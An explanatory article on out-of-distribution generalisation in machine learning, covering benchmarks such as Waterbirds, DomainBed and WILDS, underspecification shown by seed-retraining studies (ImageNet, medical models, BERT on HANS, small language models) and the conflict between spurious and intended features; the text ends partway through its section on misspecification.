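# Underspecified tasks and out-of-distribution generalisation: what benchmark results can show about a method

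## Training, held-out tests and out-of-distribution benchmarks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to predict correctly on data that differs systematically from its training data. For example, a tumour detector may be used on slides from a hospital that stains tissue differently, or a wildlife classifier on photographs from a new camera in another forest. Models often do much worse on such data than on data like their training data. One reason is that many tasks are underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the training data about equally well and make different predictions only on new kinds of data. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods to reduce this loss of accuracy and compare them on benchmarks, which are shared collections of datasets with fixed scoring rules.

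### Training and the held-out test

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as the name of the bird in it. A predictor is a function f that takes x and returns a guess at y. A feature is any property of the input that the guess can depend on, such as the shape of a beak or the colour of the background. A modern neural network learns its features from raw pixels during training, without anyone listing them.

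A loss function ℓ measures how wrong one guess is. If examples come from a probability distribution P, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or population risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has P, only a sample of n examples from it. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss on the sample,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

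and this procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A network with enough parameters can push R̂ to nearly zero by fitting every training example, so a low training loss is little evidence of accuracy on new examples. The usual check is to split the data at random before training and hold one part out. For a predictor that had no access to that part, accuracy there is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on P. With 1,000 test images and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000), or about 0.7 percentage points. This holds however the network works inside, but the estimate applies to future examples only if they also come from P.

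The held-out score guarantees nothing about performance on any other distribution Q. Q may put most of its weight on inputs that P almost never produces, and a predictor can fail on all of those while its score on P barely changes. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the standard workflow as splitting the data at random, choosing a family of models, fitting by ERM, and then adjusting the design by trial and error on a validation set. Every step uses data from the training distribution, called in-distribution (ID) data, so none of them constrains what the predictor does elsewhere.

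### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a small dataset by cutting birds out of labelled photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, but in the test set each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

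Bird and background together define four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists in full:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A predictor that classifies images by background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), and it would score about the same on a random held-out sample from the same mixture. It scores 50% on the evenly split test set and zero on images of waterbirds over land.

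Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the four groups, exposes such a predictor. It is also a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, provided that the kind of images within each group stays the same, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM. It fitted the training set perfectly and reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average is an ID figure because they weighted the groups by their training proportions. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was close to the background-only predictor, with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, yet its average accuracy was still 93.8%.

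ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the correlation in training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) built versions of the dataset and found that this accuracy was 91.9% when 50% of birds had the matching background, 73.8% when 95% did, and 38.4% when all did. The 73.8% comes from nearly the same experiment as the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues, so even the baseline varies by more than ten points with the details of training.

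Waterbirds is still used, for example in *SAGE* (2026), but it was built to compare training procedures and is less suited to testing ready-made models. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that multimodal language models also do worse on some pairings of bird and background, though it adds that the pasted images may confuse these models simply because they look unnatural.

### What makes a feature spurious

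Most researchers would call the background in Waterbirds a spurious feature, but they do not all mean the same thing by "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither quantity causes the other and they move together by chance or because a third quantity drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) surveyed 287 papers and found only 12 that used the word in this causal sense. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it does not generalise to new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected that relying on the correlation does harm (80) or that a human would not use it (53). Some papers fall into more than one category.

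The senses often agree, as they do for a pneumonia detector that Bell and Wang discuss. It had learned to recognise a metal token that radiology technicians lay in the corner of an X-ray. The token's placement varies slightly between hospitals, as does the rate of pneumonia, so the token helped to predict the disease. The token does not cause pneumonia, no doctor would diagnose from it, it may not predict the disease at another hospital, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

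A correlation can also be spurious in one sense and not the other. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough that a forecaster could use it to predict tides.

OOD benchmarks measure accuracy on new data, so the relevant sense of "spurious" is the one concerned with generalisation. In this sense, a spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can weaken or reverse elsewhere. An intended feature is a property that the task's designers want predictions to be based on, such as the shape of the bird. Whether a property is spurious or intended depends on the task. Teney and colleagues point out that colour and texture often mislead in object recognition but are sensible to rely on for traffic signs.

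We also need to specify which distributions "elsewhere" refers to. Bell and Wang observe that authors rarely say which distributions a correlation should generalise to, and no correlation holds in all of them. In Waterbirds, the intended distributions are explicitly defined as any mixture of the four groups. For most real tasks, somebody has to choose the distributions, and a benchmark reflects one such choice.

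### How an OOD benchmark works

Benchmark designers start from data that comes in several domains, each a source with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one style of drawing. DomainBed, a widely used test suite for image classifiers, shows the procedure clearly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran it as follows:

1. Take a dataset with several domains and hide one of them.
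2. Train each method on the remaining domains, trying 20 random settings of its hyperparameters (the learning rate and other choices that training itself does not make).
3. Choose one of the 20 settings by a fixed rule for model selection.
4. Measure accuracy on the hidden domain.
5. Hide each domain in turn and average the accuracies, then average over datasets and rank the methods by the result.

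They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The first release compared ERM with eight alternatives. One, CORAL, penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. Another, group DRO, gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors.

The third step is harder than it looks, because the experimenter must choose a setting without using data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for making this choice. The first takes the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and takes the setting that does best on the omitted domains. The third uses data from the hidden domain itself, so they call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

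The seven datasets in that release differ widely:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits in red or blue, with three different relations between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Handwritten digits at six angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
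| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, real photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals at four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

On PACS, for example, ERM scored 88.1% with art held out, 77.9% with cartoons, 97.8% with photographs and 79.1% with sketches under the first selection rule, an average of 85.7%. Its averages on the seven datasets ranged from 41.2% to 98.0%, and the ranking uses their mean, 67.0%. A gain of seven points on one dataset, with no change on the other six, raises this mean by as much as a gain of one point on each. Someone whose problem resembles only one of the datasets would want to know which kind of gain a method had made.

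DomainBed relies heavily on changes of artistic style, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that these are realistic, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets around changes that practitioners do face. In some, the test domains are new. For example, one dataset has 203,029 camera-trap photographs from 323 cameras, and the model must recognise animals at cameras absent from training. In others, the test domains also appear in training and only their proportions change, as in Waterbirds. One of these has 448,000 online comments, and the model must detect the toxic ones. Its score is its lowest accuracy on any group of comments that mention a particular demographic identity. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

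Camelyon17 is probably the best-known WILDS dataset. Its inputs are small square patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, taken from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether the centre of the patch contains tumour tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 ID test patches from the same slides, and 85,054 OOD test patches from ten slides at another hospital. The remaining hospital supplies validation data. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

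Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% ID accuracy for ERM on Camelyon17 and 70.3% at the new hospital, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap. The ID patches come from the same slides as the training patches, which probably makes them easier, and the tumours at the test hospital might be harder for any model to spot. Koh and colleagues discuss this second problem in general terms and recommend testing for it by adding some data from the test domain to the training set and checking whether accuracy there recovers. When they moved one of the ten test-hospital slides in Camelyon17 into the training set, accuracy on the other nine was significantly higher, so at least part of the gap comes from the change of hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

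WILDS is also a selected sample. Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which ERM lost substantial accuracy, and left out several real changes that had little effect on accuracy, such as a change of location in images for autonomous driving. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to spur new methods, but it means the ten datasets cannot show how often a change of domain substantially lowers accuracy in practice.

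### From a ranking to a new task

Suppose a radiology department wants to train a pneumonia detector on X-rays from three hospitals and use it at a fourth, from which it has no labelled images. It looks for a training method in a published ranking based on results for sketches, rotated digits and camera-trap photographs. The differences near the top may be slight (in DomainBed's first release, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point), but even a clear winner might not work best on X-rays. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that each method assumes a different kind of regularity across domains, that nobody can test the assumption in advance, and that performance therefore depends on the problem. The winner's assumption suited the benchmark's domains, but whether it suits X-rays depends on which features predict pneumonia at the three hospitals and which of them still do at the fourth.

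## Underspecification: many predictors fit the training data equally well

X-rays from three hospitals may contain several features that predict pneumonia, and a network that relied on any one of them could score about the same on held-out images from those hospitals. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for this ambiguity in models for images, medicine and language. They usually trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and checked whether the copies still behaved alike on new kinds of data.

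### The set of near-optimal predictors

Let F be the family of predictors that a training procedure can produce, such as every setting of the weights of one network, and let R(f) again be the expected loss on the training distribution P. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, near-optimal risk, and they write F* for the set of these predictors. They do not say how similar the risks must be. With an explicit tolerance ε, the set is

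F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε},

where R_min is the lowest risk that any predictor in F achieves.

The choice of ε can decide whether a task counts as underspecified. In Waterbirds, a perfect bird recogniser and a predictor that looks only at the background differ by five percentage points in ID accuracy. If we use the error rate as the loss, both belong to F* only when ε is at least 0.05. In the version of the dataset where every training bird has the matching background, both are perfect on ID data and belong to F* for any ε. There is little point in setting ε below the standard error of the held-out test.

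F* is defined only by ID risk, so its definition does not specify how differently its members behave on other distributions or how likely training is to return each of them. A large F* is harmless if all its members make the same predictions wherever the model will be used.

Statisticians had similar ideas earlier. The Rashomon set contains the models of a given class whose training loss or ID risk lies below a threshold, so it is almost the same set as F*. Predictive multiplicity means that models which fit the data about equally well make conflicting predictions for the same individuals. Teney and colleagues point out that both ideas concern ID data. When two predictors give different answers, at least one is wrong, so two predictors with 5% ID error can disagree on at most 10% of ID inputs. This limit does not apply to OOD data. The perfect bird recogniser and the background predictor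 disagree on 5% of images from the training mixture and on every image of a bird over the wrong background.

Teney and colleagues include OOD behaviour in their own definition of underspecification, which they give for tasks with two labels. From a family of models H, they take the largest subset H′ whose members all have low training and validation risk and make predictions that differ from one another on nearly all OOD inputs. They define the degree of underspecification as the ratio of volumes vol(H′)/vol(H).

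This is hard to use as a measurement. With two labels, if predictors B and C each disagree with A on nearly every input, they must mostly agree with each other, so no three predictors can all meet the last condition. Volume also depends on how one parameterises the network and need not match the probability that training ends up in a given region. Teney and colleagues train several models at once with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features, and treat the number of models they can fit this way as an indication of how underspecified the task is.

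### An epidemic forecast

The clearest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper has only two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on while nearly everyone is susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic S is almost equal to N, so the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference, and any pair (β, D) that gives the right difference fits them.

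The size of the peak depends on the product βD instead. Infections stop growing when βS/N = 1/D, which means S = N/(βD). To find how many people are infected at that moment, divide the second equation by the first:

dI/dS = −1 + N/(βD·S).

Integrating from the start, where S ≈ N and I ≈ 0, gives I = N − S + (N/βD) ln(S/N). Substituting S = N/(βD) gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

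I_peak/N = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

Three pairs with the same early growth rate give very different peaks:

| β (per day) | D (days) | Growth rate β − 1/D | βD | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 40% |

Suppose the disease starts with 10 cases in a city of a million. After two weeks, about 660 people are infected under each of the three pairs. The totals differ by about 1%, far less than the noise in real case counts. A health service planning hospital beds would still need to know which pair is right.

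D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early infections by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. Pairs with the same growth rate have almost the same error, so the final pair depended on the starting value of D. Different starting values gave forecasts that matched the early infections equally well, but their predicted peaks sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

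The simulated data came from the same equations, so the model was correct and the true parameters were in F*. The example therefore has no structural conflict, where the best ID predictor must use a spurious feature. A predictor that fit the early data perfectly could also forecast accurately, but the fit did not guarantee it. More precise counts from the same two weeks would hardly help, so epidemiologists use outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious. If they learn that D is 5 days, β must be 0.5 and the forecast peak is 23%.

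### Genetic scores and random features

Linear models are also underspecified when several inputs carry nearly the same information. A polygenic risk score, for example, predicts a trait as a weighted sum over genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which of them affects the trait, so geneticists often group them into clusters and keep one variant from each.

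D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each time choosing different genetic variants to represent the same clusters. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 1 would mean that both groups put the scores in the same order. Choosing the score that did best on British data would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for the other group. Variants chosen by a standard software tool did slightly better than randomly chosen ones on British participants and no better on the others.

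D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified neural network, f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx), in which W is a matrix of fixed random weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts only θ. When the network has more neurons than there are training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and they study the smallest. In the limit of large models and datasets, two networks with independent draws of W have the same ID error but compute functions that differ nearly as much as that error allows. For any one draw, adding some small constant shift to the inputs roughly triples the network's error but barely affects a network with another draw. However, an adversary would have to choose that shift, so the result does not show how often natural changes in the data affect networks this differently.

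### Testing for underspecification by retraining

Nobody can list the members of F* for a deep network. D'Amour and colleagues sampled a few by retraining the same model with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate specific behaviours that ID testing does not check. A stress test may compare performance across subgroups, use data from a changed distribution, or alter an input in a way that should not change the prediction.

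The evidence for underspecification is that models with equal in-distribution scores differ from one another on the stress test. Low accuracy on the test is not enough, because structural conflict would also lower it. But if structural conflict were the only cause, we would expect identically trained models to share the same defects.

Some differences would appear by chance, so they made three checks. First, the spread of stress-test scores should be large compared with the spread of ID scores, or with the differences between kinds of model. Second, small differences in ID score should not predict which models do best on the stress test. If they did, ordinary validation could pick out those models, and the tolerance used for F* would be too loose. Third, the differences should be systematic, meaning that some models treat certain inputs differently and have not just made a few more unlucky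 mistakes.

For their largest image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet's labelled photographs, each with a different random seed. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same pretrained weights. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, and ObjectNet shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for corruptions at their highest strength.

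| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread under pixelation was more than 20 times the in-distribution (ID) spread. On the corruption tests, the confidence interval for every correlation with ID accuracy included zero. ID accuracy predicted ObjectNet accuracy better, at least for BiT, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (0.13 to 0.71).

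D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the networks differed systematically on ObjectNet by comparing the spread of their accuracies with the spread expected if errors fell at random among them. For ResNet-50, the p-value was 0.203 on ImageNet (in-distribution) and 0.002 on ObjectNet (out-of-distribution), so chance could explain the differences on ImageNet but is unlikely to explain those on ObjectNet.

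Pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. Some of this increase comes from lower accuracy, since two networks that misclassify the same image can give different wrong labels, so the test on the spread of accuracies is better evidence.

### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. Accuracy varied more between the networks on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but the difference in spread was still statistically significant after allowing for this (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks were also about equally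 well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequency of disease about equally well, but their calibration clearly differed on the new camera. A clinic that used a fixed probability as its threshold for referral could therefore refer different patients depending on the random initial weights.

The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Ten networks varied more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole, but chance could easily explain this for all but one skin type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). One such p-value among four tests is not very convincing. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

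D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The timing and combination of blood tests depend partly on how closely staff are watching a patient, so a model can predict injury from the pattern of tests rather than from the patient's physiology. The researchers trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs, and then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant. Performance fell and became more variable. Two networks that differed only in their seed also changed their decisions for mostly different patients.

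In a preliminary experiment, they removed the time information before training and got the same ID performance. This is evidence that the problem was underspecification, at least for that feature, because the network had used the time of day but did not need it to predict well on ID data.

### Language models before 2021

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. They changed only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

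The stress test, HANS, tests for shortcuts that work on MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". The table shows accuracy over the 100 copies on five kinds of sentence pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Construction | Example of a first sentence and a second that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
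|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot / The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The cook near the guard saw the guests / The guests saw the guard | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The clerks met the poet who the mayor likes / The poet met the mayor | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The clerks met the poet and the mayor / The poet met the mayor | 12% | 72% | 45% |
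| Passive | The pilot was thanked by the nurse / The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The differences between copies look systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who divided the 100 copies into those that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed. The two groups lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

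In the last row of the table, all 100 copies failed on passives, so retraining with new seeds would not have revealed any ambiguity there. MNLI may lack the information needed to get passives right, or it may leave their treatment open and every copy happened to learn the same one. Variation between seeds can show that a task is underspecified, but a task may still be underspecified when the seeds agree.

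D'Amour and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with a larger version of BERT and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07.

They used the same five pretrained models to study gender stereotypes. In one task, the model scores how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they measured whether a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man, then correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. A correlation near zero would mean that the gaps did not follow employment patterns. Across the 100 fine-tuned models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although task scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second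 task, which was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT tended to have similar gender correlations, especially on the pronoun task. Most users download such a model already pretrained, so the developer's pretraining seed has influenced how strongly their fine-tuned model will rely on the stereotype. Fine-tuning it again with new seeds explores only part of F*.

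### Seed studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has trained language models from scratch with many seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the definition of underspecification. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fits both the grammatical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a simpler rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The rules differ on a sentence like "The dog that can swim does bark". The grammatical rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" On test sentences of this sort, a model scores 100% if it always uses the grammatical rule and 0% if it always uses the simpler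 one.

The training data also contained ordinary statements, some of which favoured the grammatical rule and some the simple one. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds of each model size with 90% of these statements favouring the grammatical rule. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. So each larger model behaved more consistently, but the results varied more between seeds. Changing the mixture changed the proportion of seeds that learned each rule, but some models learned the simple rule even when every statement favoured the grammatical one.

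They found a similar split in arithmetic. Transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models trained from the 200 seeds fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

Larger models can also vary less between random seeds. Zhao and colleagues took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset their final layers to random values 80 times, and trained the resulting copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the required format and others did not, whereas all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it. But this experiment tests whether a model learns a skill that its training data teaches. A model can learn every such skill while the data still leaves open which of several rules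 it will follow.

Other studies have also found differences between language models trained with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard question sets was stable across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model that had also shown sudden jumps in training loss. Individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same models and found that some seeds of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters.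 *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Seeds of larger models diverged early in training and later became more alike again, but seeds of the smallest models never did.

Results can also be stable across a broad range of tests. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports results for three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger gaps tended to occur where accuracy was low.

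Fine-tuning seems to be less stable, including on ID data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 over five seeds on one standard language task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question benchmark. Such large variation makes training methods harder to compare, but it is not by itself evidence of underspecification. If the runs already differ on ID data, some are worse models, and ordinary validation can reject them.

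All of these models are small by current standards, because training dozens of copies of a large model is too expensive. It is an open question whether copies of the largest models would still learn different rules when two rules fit their training data equally well.

### Are seed effects too small to matter?

DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he liked D'Amour and colleagues' explanation but found their neural network experiments "not that compelling". The largest standard deviation in the ImageNet-C results was 2.4 points, which Shah considered small given how drastically the images had changed.

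The comparison between ResNet-50 and BiT supports this objection. Under pixelation, the two differ by 36 points on average, which is 15 times the standard deviation between ResNet-50 seeds. On ObjectNet they differ by 26 points, while seeds of the same network differ by a fraction of a point. Someone choosing an image classifier for corrupted photographs should consider the architecture and pretraining data before the seed.

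Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives further reason to be careful with small differences. A test set is finite, so two networks with exactly the same true accuracy will usually get different scores on it. Jordan derived a way to subtract this noise. If err_S is a network's error rate on a test set S of n examples, the variance of the true error rate between runs is estimated by

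(n/(n − 1)) × [Var(err_S) − (1/n²) Σ Var(errᵢ)],

where errᵢ is 1 if the network gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise, and all variances are taken over training runs. The sum is the variance we would see if the errors on different examples were independent. Any excess means that some networks are better than others across many examples.

Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the corrected standard deviation of ID accuracy was only 0.034 points, so almost all of the apparent difference between seeds was noise. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Jordan's results therefore show that the seed has a real effect on OOD accuracy and hardly any on ID accuracy. The OOD effect is still small, since the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by just over one point.

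On other stress tests, the seed matters as much as the choice of model. The correlations of 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task nearly cover the range of 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers had found across different types of model. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models, the overall scores of the five pretrained BERTs differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time. Results on HANS and question formation varied even more with the seed.

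One possible reason scores vary more on HANS and the question-formation test than on corrupted photographs is that the first two each isolate a single choice between two rules. A model that switches rules can therefore go from almost always wrong to often or always right. Accuracy on corrupted photographs depends on many features, and differences in how networks use them could largely cancel out in the average. If so, networks with similar overall OOD scores could still differ greatly on particular kinds of input.

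The comparison of seeds with architectures is also imperfect. ResNet-50 and BiT differ by ten points in ID accuracy, so under any strict tolerance they do not belong to the same F*, and the gap between them does not measure underspecification. Varying only the seed reveals only the predictors that one training procedure tends to find. D'Amour and colleagues say their experiments underestimate the problem for this reason, and they expect that varying the optimiser, the learning rate and other routine choices would reveal a much larger set of predictors.

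How much the seed matters for a benchmark depends on the dataset. At Camelyon17's new hospital, ERM's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If two methods both vary this much and each has three runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 6.4 × √(2/3), or about 5.2 points, so a five-point lead could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 82 runs of each method. Even then, the average wouldn't show how well any one trained network performs, and a hospital uses only one. If a method produces networks that score either 0% or 100%, as most of the six-layer question-formation models did, an average of 80% means that one network in five fails completely.

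## Missing information: when the intended features do not settle the label

Retraining can find a better network only if some network that fits the training data also performs well OOD. In an underspecified task, such a network exists, but training may not find it. In other tasks, none exists because the spurious feature contains information about the label that the intended features lack. The best ID predictor must then use the spurious feature, so good OOD accuracy requires giving up some ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) call this structural conflict misspecification in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Both problems can produce the same low benchmark score, but more data or a better training method can fix only some of these failures.

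### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the definitions that separate the two situations. Let X be the input, Y the label and Φ(X) the intended features. They assume that these features are invariant, meaning that the expected label given Φ(X) is the same in every domain. The features are fully informative if, in every domain,

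Y ⊥ X | Φ(X).

This means that once we know the intended features, the rest of the input doesn't help us predict the label. The features are partially informative if this fails in at least one domain. Someone who knew the bird's shape could then predict the label better by also looking at the background.

Features can be fully informative without determining the label. Suppose an annotator recognises every bird, but a faulty keyboard reverses 10% of the answers at random. No predictor can then have an expected accuracy above 90%. The shape of the bird is still fully informative, because the background doesn't help predict which answers the keyboard reversed.

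### One task with three kinds of training data

In this example, images of handwritten digits are labelled 0 for digits below five and 1 for the others, with equal numbers of each label. Each image is red or green. The intended feature is the digit's shape, and colour is spurious. Colour agrees with the label if an image labelled 1 is green or an image labelled 0 is red, which is true of only 10% of the test images. The table compares a rule that follows the digit with one that follows the colour. Where colour agrees with the label on 85% of training images, that figure is the average of two equally large domains with 90% and 80% agreement.

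| How often each feature agrees with the label in training | Digit rule, training / test | Colour rule, training / test | Best ID predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 100%, colour 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 10% | Both are equally good |
| Digit 100%, colour 85% | 100% / 100% | 85% / 10% | Digit rule |
| Digit 75%, colour 85% (Colored MNIST) | 75% / 75% | 85% / 10% | Colour rule |

When both features always agree with the label in training, only two of the four combinations of digit and colour occur, and a predictor can give any answer on the other two. Four rules therefore fit the training data perfectly: follow the digit, follow the colour, answer 1 only if both features indicate 1, or answer 1 if either does. On the test images, following the digit scores 100%, following the colour scores 10%, and the other two rules score 55% each.

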